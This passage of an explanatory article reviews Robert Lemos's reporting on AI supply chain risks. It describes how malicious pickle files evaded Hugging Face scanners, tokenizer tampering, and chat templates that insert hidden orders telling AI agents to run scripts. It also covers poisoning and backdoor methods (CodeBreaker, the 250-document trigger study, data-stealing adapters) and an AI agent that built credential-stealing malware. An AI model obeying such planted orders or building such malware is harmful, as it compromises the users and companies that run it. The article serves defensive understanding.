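# Robert Lemos on AI supply chain risks: malicious models and poisoned data

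## What Lemos reported about downloaded AI models

Robert Lemos covers computer security for the trade publication Dark Reading. A former research engineer, he has been a journalist for more than 25 years, according to his SC Media biography. Dark Reading credits him with five awards, including one for his coverage of the Blaster worm in 2003. Since about 2021, he has written several articles on the risks companies take when they build on AI made by others. The most direct, published in February 2025, is about AI models that companies download from public websites.

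Security specialists use the term "AI supply chain" for the models, training data and code libraries that an AI system takes from outside, and for the sites that host them. Some government guidance defines it more broadly, and NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* also has chapters on hardware and third-party services. The idea comes from ordinary software. A typical program contains many components that strangers wrote, and an attacker who corrupts one can reach everyone who installs it.

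### How a company comes to run a stranger's model

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Training a large model costs more than most companies could justify, so many use weights that someone else has published on a model repository, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. The best-known repository is Hugging Face.

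A company that wants a model to sort customer complaints can download one from Hugging Face. An engineer picks a model and writes its name into a short script, and a code library then fetches the files and loads them into memory. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a Hugging Face model contains code as well as weights, configurations and information for developers. The engineer may train the model further on the company's own complaints before putting it into service. The company signs no contract and doesn't need to know who uploaded the model. The model's name doesn't reliably identify its source either. Unit 42 found that an attacker can re-register an abandoned name and supply new files to any system that still fetches the model by name alone.

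Cost is one reason to accept these risks. IT Brew's *Are open source and open weight AI models worth the risk* points out that a company with suitable hardware may pay less to run such a model than to buy AI use by the token (the small unit of text by which providers charge). Convenience is another reason. *Hugging Face*, from heise online, mentions "slimmed-down" versions of models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen that run on weaker machines. Often the person who made the smaller version has no connection with the original developer, so users have to trust a second person they don't know.

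A malicious model can also benefit from the privileges it is given. In Protect AI's *To Spot Attacks Through AI Models, Companies Need Visibility*, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the AI security firm, said that models tend to run with very high privilege inside an organisation because they have to take input from its data sources.

### The argument of the February 2025 article

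Lemos's *Open Source AI Models*, published in February 2025, starts from a discovery by ReversingLabs, a software supply chain security firm. On 3 February the firm had published an analysis of two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code, although the site's automated checks had tagged them "No issue". The models looked like proofs of concept rather than part of a live campaign. Lemos argued more generally that most companies are setting up internal AI projects with models from public repositories, and that these downloads can contain executable code and other flaws, some of which the repositories' checks miss. He concluded that companies have to do their own checking and should manage a model like any other open source dependency, meaning freely published software that their products rely on.

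Downloaded AI models can contain executable code because many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can run code when someone loads the file. People who don't sell scanners also see this risk. SoS-VO's *ML Model Repositories* describes a talk by two researchers at Dropbox, the file storage company, on several ways to spread malware through Hugging Face models. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in Communications of the ACM, lists pre-trained models among the main routes into a software supply chain, along with tampered libraries and compromised development tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns that pre-trained models and third-party datasets can already be compromised when someone obtains them.

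Two malicious files with a clean tag are enough to prove that scanning misses some, but Lemos gave no figures for how often this happens. Protect AI scanned Hugging Face when the site held more than 540,000 models and reported 3,354 unsafe ones. Hugging Face's own scanner had missed about 1,350 of these, or 40%, though "unsafe" is Protect AI's own category and can include files that nobody meant to be harmful. Deliberately malicious files appear to be much rarer. Digital Watch's *Hackers exploit AI* cites a study by the software company JFrog and Hugging Face, which found 400 models with malicious code among more than a million. Digital Watch calls this a chance of roughly 1%, but it is about 0.04%, or one in 2,500. A given company's chance of picking a malicious model may differ, since people download some models far more than others.

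I think the weak point is the step from these premises to the conclusion.

Hugging Face's scan is not enough, since it tagged two bad files as clean. A company's own scan would not necessarily do better. If the company ran PickleScan, one of the tools Hugging Face uses, it would miss the same files. Dor Tumarkin of the security firm Checkmarx complained that PickleScan works from a list of forbidden functions and that an attacker can always find one that isn't on it. Lemos's advice to change the file format is better because it removes most of what a scanner would have to catch.

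The comparison with open source dependencies partly holds. Companies already know how to keep an inventory of outside software, watch for updates and ask who maintains a component, but nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA draws the same comparison in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*. It adds that outsiders can gain confidence that a model has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, if its developer trained it on public data or in a publicly verifiable way. Most developers of open models don't offer that. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that an attacker can take an existing model and train it further on poisoned data. Lemos's article lists backdoors among the risks but doesn't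 discuss them further.

### The survey behind the 61%

Lemos wrote that 61% of companies build their own AI tools on open source models. He relied on an IBM-sponsored Morning Consult survey of 2,400 IT decision-makers. In its press release, IBM (2024) made a looser claim, that six in ten respondents reported "using open-source ecosystems as an AI tool source".

These are different claims. PyTorch, a free code library for building models, is part of the open source ecosystem, so a company that used it to train a model from scratch could truthfully answer yes to IBM's version without downloading anyone else's weights. The release also doesn't mention companies creating their own tools in connection with this figure.

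Morning Consult surveyed 2,413 people online in twelve countries between 30 October and 13 November 2024, and did not weight the data. All of them worked at director level or above in companies with at least 101 employees, so "61% of companies" means about six in ten senior technology staff at medium-sized and large firms. Directors may also not know what their engineers download, which would make the true figure higher.

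In the same release, more than 80% of respondents said that open source was the basis for 25% or more of the AI platforms and solutions at their company. This is hard to reconcile with the first figure. If both figures describe the same people, about a fifth of them work at companies that use open source AI but don't count open source among the places they get AI tools. They may have bought products that contain open models, or some of them may have been guessing. The first explanation would support Lemos's argument, since a company can acquire a stranger's model through a supplier without choosing it.

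IBM had reason to want a high number because it owns Red Hat, which sells open source software. It used the survey to promote open source, noting that 51% of companies using open source tools reported a positive return on their AI investment, compared with 41% of the others. Lemos used a figure from this promotion in his warning. His argument still holds after the correction because it requires only that many companies be exposed, not 61% specifically.

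### Who speaks in the article, and who gives the advice

Lemos quotes four people, all from firms whose products a reader worried about these risks might buy: Tomislav Pericin, chief software architect at ReversingLabs; Tom Bonner, vice president of research at HiddenLayer; Tumarkin, who directs application security research at Checkmarx; and Andrew Stiefel, a senior product manager at Endor Labs. HiddenLayer advertises a platform for defending AI systems, Checkmarx promotes its ranking as a leader in software supply chain security, and Endor Labs sells tools for managing open source dependencies. ReversingLabs reproduces the summary line of Lemos's article in its own newsroom. Lemos quotes nobody from Hugging Face or from a company that runs downloaded models.

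This is a reason for care, but it doesn't count equally against everything they said. Anyone with a spare computer can test whether a pickle file runs code, and Checkmarx explains the danger with a model that Yannic Kilcher, a researcher and YouTuber, built for a video on this point. Whether a scanner flags a given file can also be tested, and the result doesn't depend on who sells a competing product. Bonner, however, told Lemos that he had seen "multiple" organisations compromised through machine learning models, without naming any of them. His claim may well be true, but readers have only his word for it, and it is the article's only evidence of actual victims.

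Lemos himself advises companies to have robust ways of detecting flaws and malicious code in their supply chains, to move from pickle to Safetensors (a format that stores only numbers and descriptive data), and to understand the licences on the models they use. Pericin warns against relying on a repository's safety checks. Stiefel compares models with open source dependencies and suggests looking at a model's source, the development activity around it, its popularity, and its operational and security risks. Popularity seems to have since proved a poor signal. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI release with more than 200,000 downloads.

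In places, it is slightly unclear whether a claim is Lemos's own or a source's. His sentence about licences comes immediately before Stiefel's list and seems to come from the same conversation. The recommendation of Safetensors is more clearly his own, and none of the four firms would obviously profit from it.

### Licences and alignment

Licensing is one of two risks Lemos adds that don't involve hidden code. Developers often call a model open source when they have released only the weights, without the training data and code needed to reproduce it, and the licence on those weights may not meet open source standards. Stiefel told him that the model file, the weights and the training data could each have a different licence. A company that builds a commercial product on such a model might break one of them without knowing.

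The other is alignment, which Lemos defines as how well a model's output matches the values of its developers and users. As examples, he says researchers found that DeepSeek would help users create malware, and that researchers had jailbroken OpenAI's o3-mini, meaning they got it to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

Licensing problems belong under the same heading as malware in a limited way, because a company faces both when somebody decides to download a model, and it can deal with neither unless it knows which models it has. But techniques for catching malware are useless against licensing problems, which involve no attacker and which a lawyer can find by reading the license.

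Alignment fits less well among the risks of downloaded models. OpenAI did not release o3-mini's weights, so no company could have downloaded it from Hugging Face, and the example suggests that jailbreaks are a problem for AI models in general. Malware in a model file attacks the company that loads it, whereas a model that writes malware on request mainly endangers other people. Pericin himself called alignment "a whole other discipline".

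Lemos's view has some merit. When a company runs a model itself, no outside provider watches for abuse, and whoever last modified the model may have removed its safeguards. Vicens reported for Reuters in January 2026, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, that researchers had found removed guardrails in hundreds of open-source models running on servers. This matters when choosing a model to download, since a buyer would want to know if someone had removed its safeguards. But the main danger in that report was that criminals could take over the computers running the models, which can also happen with a model that no one has tampered with if its server is badly protected.

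### Lemos's other articles on the subject

At least three other articles by Lemos touch on the AI supply chain. The earliest, Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems*, appears to date from 2021, judging by the events it mentions. It mostly covers academic research on fooling image recognition. Lemos also reported that the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, had identified 78 threats to machine learning systems and placed data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful examples in training data, among the most serious. Eugene Neelou of the AI security firm Adversa told him that attacks on real AI systems would become "as common as spam or ransomware".

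In early 2022, Lemos described a 2019 paper in Dark Reading's *Machine Learning in 2022*. The paper showed that a compromised training service could put a backdoor in a neural network, and that the backdoor survived when someone retrained the network for another task. Lemos also included the view of Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at the security company Sophos, who thought most such attacks were still years away because attackers had much simpler tools that still worked.

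The February 2025 article came next. *LLMs' AI-generated code remains wildly insecure*, which Lemos probably wrote the same year, is mainly about tests by the security firm Veracode. The firm tested more than 100 language models and found that only 55% of the code they wrote passed a security scan. The article mentions poisoned datasets as one of several problems that such models still have.

Neelou's forecast has not been very accurate so far. In the 2025 article Bonner, who had a commercial interest in saying otherwise, conceded that compromise through a model was "not an everyday occurrence such as ransomware or phishing campaigns". Saxe's view has been more accurate. The files that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face contained ordinary malicious code, in a format that security researchers had been warning about for years, rather than a subtle backdoor in the weights.

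## Model files that run code when loaded

A malicious model file is a model download that carries ordinary malware, which attacks the computer that loads it regardless of what the model has learned. Some of these files contain no working model. A backdoored model instead does its damage through its answers. If the company that sorts customer complaints downloaded a malicious file, the malware could steal passwords from the server before the model had read any complaints. A backdoored model would load normally, sort most complaints correctly and go wrong only when a complaint contained the trigger.

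"Backdoor" is a confusing term because security firms also use it for malware that gives an attacker remote access. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* uses "embedded backdoors" to mean code in Hugging Face model files that runs system commands when someone loads the file. The two kinds of attack can also overlap. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes a technique called Sleepy Pickle, in which malicious code hidden in one file tampers with a model on the victim's computer to make it misbehave. The difference matters mostly for defence, because a malware scanner has some code to look for in a malicious file, while a backdoored model may contain only numbers.

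### How loading a pickle file runs code

A Python program keeps its data in memory as objects, which disappear when the program stops. Serialization turns those objects into a file so another program can load them later. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and loading the file runs those instructions in order.

Most of the instructions in a pickle file are simple, such as making a list and putting some numbers in it. Some objects need more than that, so pickle also has an instruction that tells Python to call a named function. By default, Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding an object.

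Yannic Kilcher's demonstration model, "totally-harmless-model", uses this instruction to open a web page. The user downloads the model and loads it with PyTorch, a common machine learning library whose standard file format contains a pickle. As Python processes the pickle, it reaches the instruction and opens the web browser at Kilcher's address, before the user has asked the model a question. The page displays the warning that "something as simple as loading a model can execute arbitrary code". According to Sonatype's *AI Model Security*, the other files in the download may well be legitimate model data.

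An attacker could replace the browser with any other function, which would run with the same rights as the person or server loading the model. Sonatype also describes a model by security researcher Peng Ruikai that, once loaded, waits for a stranger to connect and type commands. Making such a file takes little skill. For Checkmarx's *The Hidden Supply Chain Risks in Open-Source AI Models*, a researcher used a short script to modify a copy of GPT-2, a popular older language model, to run extra code when loaded.

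### The two models that Hugging Face's scanner passed

The two models in Lemos's article used pickle in this way. ReversingLabs found that each contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's machine and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. The firm named the technique "nullifAI" because it got around Hugging Face's protections.

PickleScan, the tool that should have caught the malicious files, missed them for two reasons. The files were compressed in an unusual way, which probably kept the scanner from looking inside. Their pickle instructions were also broken partway through. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python runs instructions as it reads them and stops only at an invalid one, so it ran the malicious code, which came before the broken part.

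ReversingLabs tested this explanation by making two harmless files that each wrote a short text to disk when loaded. The files were identical except for one byte, which left one of them damaged. PickleScan flagged the intact file. For the damaged file, it reported an error and no dangerous functions, but loading that file still wrote the text.

The unusual compression also prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening the files, so an engineer who tried to load one normally would have got an error message and no infection. This supports the firm's view that someone was trying out an idea, and it makes these two files less dangerous than their mistaken "No issue" tags suggest. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to find threats in broken files. Lemos's article mentions neither the loading problem nor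 the fix.

### Why a list of forbidden functions falls short

PickleScan's list catches the obvious cases, but Python has a very large standard library, and a computer used for machine learning usually has many more libraries installed. Any of these libraries may contain a function that can run code indirectly and isn't on the list.

In *Free Hugs*, Checkmarx describes finding such a function in one of Python's own debugging tools. The firm told PickleScan's author, who replied promptly and added it to the list, and Hugging Face soon had the new version. Checkmarx then found another function in the standard library and a third in PyTorch itself. A scanner for PyTorch models can hardly treat that last function as suspicious every time it appears.

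Checkmarx argued for the opposite approach, allowing only functions on an approved list, but admitted that such a list would be hard to build and might not keep up with what real models need. PyTorch has since adopted roughly this approach. From version 2.6, its loading function accepts only weights and a limited set of other objects by default. For a company that loads its models with PyTorch, that default probably offers more protection than any scanner, as long as nobody turns it off to load a model it blocks.

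Hugging Face has not claimed that its scanner is enough, and its documentation explains the danger of pickle in detail. According to ReversingLabs, the company saw three options (banning pickle files, doing nothing or making them as safe as possible) and has been trying the third. In a September 2024 reply published by Checkmarx, Hugging Face gave the general advice that "users should not load models from repositories they don't know or trust". The reply concerned an outdated way of loading models made with Keras, another machine learning library, rather than PickleScan. The advice is sensible, but awkward for a site whose purpose is to let strangers share models.

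More gaps in pickle scanners have turned up since Lemos wrote. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* reported four flaws in picklescan in 2025, and BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerabilities reported in PickleScan* describes three more that JFrog found, which were fixed in version 0.0.31. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits reports that no scanner on Hugging Face detected a malicious pickle the firm had uploaded to a test repository there.

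In March 2026, a researcher using the name halaali198 (2026) described a fake copy of the Chinese language model Qwen2 in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. The fake was downloaded 108 times in three days, and every scanner on the site had either passed it or not yet checked it. The pickle file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained no real weights. A language model of that kind takes up at least hundreds of megabytes, so the file size alone was enough to show that it was fake.

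### What Safetensors prevents

Lemos advised companies to move from pickle to Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed with EleutherAI and Stability AI. A Safetensors file contains only the model's numbers and a header that describes each block of them. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't insert one. The loader also rejects a file if the blocks listed in the header don't fill the rest of the file exactly, which stops anyone from hiding a program after the numbers.

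The advice holds up completely for weights. Following it removes the need to guess which functions are dangerous, and Checkmarx gives the same advice. Many publishers still haven't followed it. In a forum comment in March 2026, yashchhabria, who helped write a rival scanner, cited a 2025 study saying that about 45% of popular Hugging Face models still use pickle. The figure is second-hand and comes from someone with a product to promote, but it fits Bonner's complaint to Lemos that years of warnings had not got rid of the format.

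A company that wants a model available only as a pickle can convert it to a safer format, but someone has to load the pickle to convert it, so the risk moves to the computer doing the conversion. Using an isolated machine for this is safer. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* reported research showing that attackers could have hijacked Hugging Face's conversion service and altered the models passing through it.

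### Code elsewhere in the download

The bigger limit is that users download more than weights. Peng showed this with a second model, which had the same malicious code in an ordinary Python file instead of a pickle. Hugging Face had labelled his pickle model "unsafe", but not the second one.

Some models need their own Python code because their designs are too new or unusual for the standard libraries. Hugging Face's main library runs such code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. In November 2026, JFrog found an attack that relied on people turning it on. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Its configuration file pointed to Python code that collected passwords and access keys from the server and posted them to the attacker's own Hugging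 Face repository. A company that downloads models must allow traffic to Hugging Face anyway, so these uploads would not have looked very strange.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent, ARTEX, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the malware on its own machine, which published its OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights or pickle file, and Hugging Face did not warn about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victims.

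The first of these models also carried malicious pickles. Loading only Safetensors weights would have blocked those, but not the Python code in either model. To guard against that code, a company has to leave trust_remote_code off or read it before loading the model.

Even that setting has failed. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) had reported another flaw with a similar effect. These are ordinary software bugs, and the remedy is to keep the libraries up to date.

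### The tokenizer attack of May 2026

Some attacks on model downloads don't run code when the model loads. A language model outputs a series of numbers, and a tokenizer turns each one into a word or part of a word by looking it up in a table. On Hugging Face, that table is usually a plain text file called tokenizer.json, which comes with the weights.

Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, published by HiddenLayer, showed what an attacker could do by editing a model's tokenizer. If someone swapped the entries for "approve" and "reject", the user would read "approve" when the model had correctly chosen "reject". The weights would be untouched, so testing them would find nothing wrong. The damage could be worse when the output goes to a program that acts on it, since the altered text might be a command or a web address.

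According to ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers*, the attack works on Safetensors models as well as others and survives further training on a company's own data. NVIDIA, which has described the same weakness separately, explains that it survives because people often retrain a model but usually leave the tokenizer alone. ControlPlane adds that HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner for such tampering. A tampered tokenizer doesn't quite fit either definition at the start of this section, because it contains no malware and the harm doesn't come from training. For the user, it is closer to a backdoored model, but it is much easier to check because anyone with the original developer's file can compare the two.

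Dark Reading (2026) covered the research that month, but Alexander Culafi wrote the article, so it doesn't count as a later warning from Lemos.

### The malicious chat templates of November 2026

GGUF is a format that packs a model's weights, settings and tokenizer into a single file. It is popular with people who run models on their own computers. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reports that Hugging Face had more than 180,000 quantized models (copies shrunk to run on weaker machines) in January 2026, and that about 88% of them used GGUF.

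A GGUF file usually also contains a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation as input for the model. The template normally can't access the rest of the computer. JFrog knows of only one case in which a template in a GGUF file could run harmful code when loaded, and that depended on an old version of one library. But a template can add words to the conversation without showing them to the user.

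In November 2026, two attackers used the templates in model files to try to get commands run on users' computers. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published by the open source project Malspark. Three of the models came from one account. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a fake order telling any AI agent with command line access to download and run a script. The other two models had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that loading programs ignore. On 26 November, days after uploading these two models, the attacker changed their templates so that the models began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if a user pasted it into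 Windows.

The five models were downloaded 2,428 times. The report's title overstates this as "2400+ victims", since Hugging Face counts downloads and not people, as Düzgün himself notes. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) points out that loading the files did nothing unless a person pasted the command or an agent followed the order. Anyone who downloaded one of the trojan models before 26 November got the trojan without the template that would have triggered it. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

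Safetensors would have stopped half of the trojan attack, because its loader rejects extra data after the weights. It wouldn't have stopped the templates, which Safetensors models carry in a separate file. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). One of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another site for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads.

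### How common malicious models are

The best overall figure is still JFrog's 400 malicious models, or 0.04% of those it checked. If a company picked 100 models at random, its chance of getting at least one malicious model would be about 4% at JFrog's rate and 63% at the "1%" in Digital Watch. At the higher rate, almost every company with a serious AI project would have been hit by now.

Companies don't choose models at random, so a company should expect to do better than 4% if it takes its models from well-known developers, and worse if its engineers like "uncensored" models from new accounts.

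Protect AI counted 3,354 unsafe models, about 0.6% of the models then on the site and roughly fifteen times JFrog's rate. The two rates measure different things, because a scanner labels a file unsafe if it could do something dangerous, whatever the author's intent. Kilcher's model, for example, is labeled "unsafe." ReversingLabs notes that code in a pickle doesn't always indicate malicious intent, since some models run code on loading for legitimate reasons. Counts of "unsafe or suspicious" issues are an even less accurate measure of attacks, because a single file can raise several issues. Even JFrog's 400 may include some researchers' experiments.

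Malspark's result is far lower. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the five malicious ones amount to about one in 45,000. But Düzgün was looking for bad templates and hidden data, not malicious pickles. The scan also took place on a single day, two days after Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories that JFrog had reported, so it missed whatever the site had already taken down.

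The trend is harder to judge. Digital Watch reports that the number of models tripled while attacks increased sevenfold, but doesn't give the period. If both figures are right, the share of malicious models a little more than doubled, though some of the increase could be because more people were looking for them.

This is compatible with Bonner's remark to Lemos that such compromises happen, though not every day. Hugging Face has enough users for a rate of 0.04% to produce some victims. Bonner would also see more compromises than most people, because companies call his firm when something has gone wrong. Still, apart from the AI agent that stole from itself, none of the cases in this section has a confirmed victim.

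Attackers who want to infect many people have easier ways to use Hugging Face than uploading malicious models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported in December that someone had set up 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, pages for demonstrating AI applications, to advertise fake video game cheats. At least one of the installers carried malware that steals passwords and other data. None of the pages needed a model file, and there were almost nine times as many of them as malicious models in JFrog's count.

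## Poisoned data and backdoored models

Some attackers poison a model's training data simply to make the model work badly. Others do it to plant a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears.

### How planted examples teach a hidden rule

During training, a program feeds the model examples and adjusts its weights so that its answers come closer to the ones in the examples. Suppose the company that sorts customer complaints trains a model on 50,000 old complaints, and an attacker manages to add 200 more. Each of the 200 contains the phrase "per my fax of Tuesday" and carries the label "no action needed", whatever the customer is complaining about. The phrase appears nowhere else in the data, so it always occurs with that label, and the model learns to rely on it. The model still learns to sort the real complaints as it would have without the added ones.

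The company then tests the model on 1,000 complaints it had set aside. None of them mentions a fax on Tuesday, so the poisoned model scores as well as a clean one. A tester would have to guess the phrase, or something close to it, to find the backdoor this way.

The defences against malicious model files don't help here. Microsoft recommends malware scanning to guard against tampering with a model's code, but this rule exists only in the weights. Safetensors stores a poisoned model's weights the same way it stores a clean model's. The malicious chat templates that Düzgün found in November 2026 were easier to check because a person could read them.

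Retraining the model may not help either. Microsoft points to earlier work in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried several kinds of safety training on backdoored models and failed to remove the backdoors. A company that downloads a model and trains it further on its own complaints therefore can't assume that the training will remove a backdoor.

### CodeBreaker and the attacks before it

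In August 2024, Dark Reading covered CodeBreaker, a method of poisoning AI coding assistants. It is not clear that Lemos wrote the article. According to Anvilogic's *How CodeBreaker Compromises AI Systems with Stealthy Code Poisoning* (2024), the article advised developers to review suggested code for security instead of just pasting it in, and companies to check their sources of training data. It also recommended "prompt engineering", or wording requests so that the assistant writes safer code.

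*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that further trains (fine-tunes) a finished code model on code from GitHub. The attacker owns some of the GitHub repositories and can inflate their popularity so that the company is more likely to collect them. The company may scan both the code it collects and the code its model later writes, but the attacker doesn't know which scanners it uses.

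Earlier attacks did poorly against such a careful company. In the simplest one, the attacker left insecure code in the open, where a scanner could find it. COVERT hid the code in comments, which scanners generally ignore. TrojanPuzzle also used comments but left out part of the insecure code, which made the poison harder to spot. It also made the backdoor harder to trigger, because the user's prompt had to contain the missing word. The company could defeat both methods by deleting comments before training. Even if it kept them, the model would write the insecure code in plain form, where a scanner could catch it.

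Yan and colleagues put the insecure code back into the working part of the files, but first used GPT-4 to rewrite it until scanners no longer flagged it, even though the flaw remained. The model learned to write the disguised version, so scanning its suggestions didn't catch the flaw either.

For their main test, they fine-tuned a small model of 350 million parameters (another word for weights) on 80,000 Python files, including 160 poisoned ones, or 0.2%. The planted flaw would let an attacker run scripts in the pages of a website. They then collected 400 suggestions with the trigger and 400 without. After one pass through the training data, with a text comment as the trigger, they got these results:

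| Attack | Insecure suggestions with trigger | Left after scanning | Insecure suggestions without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attack | 154 | 0 | 3 |
| COVERT | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| CodeBreaker, disguised against ordinary scanners | 178 | 178 | 2 |
| CodeBreaker, disguised against GPT-4 | 185 | 185 | 1 |

CodeBreaker's best result was about 46%, which fell to 35% after two more passes. The poisoned models did as well as a clean one on general coding tests.

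The trigger was the comment "Process the proper template by calling the secure method". A developer who asked for secure code in those words would have got the flaw, which complicates the advice about prompt engineering. The backdoor was less well hidden when the researchers used a line of code as the trigger instead. In the worst case, 80 of 400 suggestions were insecure without the trigger, and a tester who read the code might have noticed.

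GPT-4 missed most of the disguised flaws across 15 types, but it still caught six out of ten for one type. It also raised false alarms on all 20 harmless snippets that used one common Python function. These tests used scanners and language models from 2024. Companies reviewing code in 2026 have much better models, which CodeBreaker may not get past.

The researchers also had ten programmers complete a task with the poisoned model, and nine accepted at least one of its two insecure suggestions. The same people also accepted the clean model's code without significant changes, so the experiment mostly shows that programmers in a laboratory accept the code they are given. That is still a good reason to follow Dark Reading's advice about reviewing code. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger tested several technical defences against poisoned code assistants in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*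 and found that most gave little protection.

Veracode's tests showed that coding assistants also write plenty of insecure code without any attacker involved. Jens Wessling, the firm's chief technology officer, told Lemos that models learn from real code, and that many of the developers who wrote it don't understand the security consequences of their choices. For most companies, these accidental flaws are probably a bigger problem than poisoning. With poisoning, though, the attacker knows which flaw to look for and has some assurance that the company's scanner won't find it first.

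### The 250-document study

In CodeBreaker, the attacker poisons fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning follows pretraining, in which language models learn from far more text, much of it from the public internet. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest study of pretraining poisoning at the time.

The researchers wanted to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained "<SUDO>". Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. A hundred documents weren't enough to backdoor any of the models reliably, but 250 worked at every size.

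They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 already meant clearly worse writing. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others, so the larger models were no more resistant.

The researchers trained each model on 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest, with 13 billion parameters, got 260 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of that total.

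The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. If the attack had depended on that share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to do the same to the largest model. From this, Davies and Gal (2025) concluded in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers may need only a small, fixed amount of poisoned data rather than a percentage of the whole.

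The total of 420,000 tokens averages 1,680 per document, but the recipe seems to allow only about 1,150, since 1,000 characters of English make roughly 250 tokens. It is unclear why the figures differ, but this hardly affects the result, because shorter documents would make the poisoned share even smaller.

Anthropic was cautious about generalising the finding. Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and earlier research had found it harder to teach a model to write insecure code or ignore its safety training. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models, and a backdoor would also have to survive the training that follows pretraining. Dark Reading's headline, "It Takes Only 250 Documents to Poison Any AI Model", went well beyond what the study showed.

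An attacker can easily write 250 documents but would find it harder to get them into the training data. Anthropic argued that this had always been the main obstacle, and that its results were therefore more useful to defenders than to attackers. But Patrick Fussell of IBM argues in CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026) that attackers can time planted material for known periods of data collection. That would improve their chances, though the documents would still have to get through the developer's filters.

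### Backdoors in models that others have modified

An attacker who wants to reach companies that download models can add a backdoor to a good open model and upload the result, which is much easier than poisoning pretraining data.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person backdoored code models on a single graphics processor, taking from 14 minutes to a few hours per model. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models put malicious code in every output.

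The attacker may not have to upload a whole model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model with less computing power, without changing its original weights. One layer of a model might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or almost 17 million. LoRA trains two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the layer. Together, the two grids contain only 65,536 numbers. People share these small add-ons, called adapters, on Hugging Face, as they do models.

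Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a 35-megabyte adapter for a drug research assistant, made with one graphics processor and 270 training examples. The adapter teaches the assistant the laboratory's terminology, but also makes it copy confidential drug data to an outside address before answering. The company could check the original model thoroughly and still miss the data theft.

An attacker can also add a backdoor without training the model. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described a backdoor that researchers had made by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the researchers chose neurons the model rarely used and set them to recognise a trigger and output a command. The trigger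 could be a change of date. The attacker needs write access to the model's weights, which might come from a stolen account, so models that a company built itself are also at risk.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

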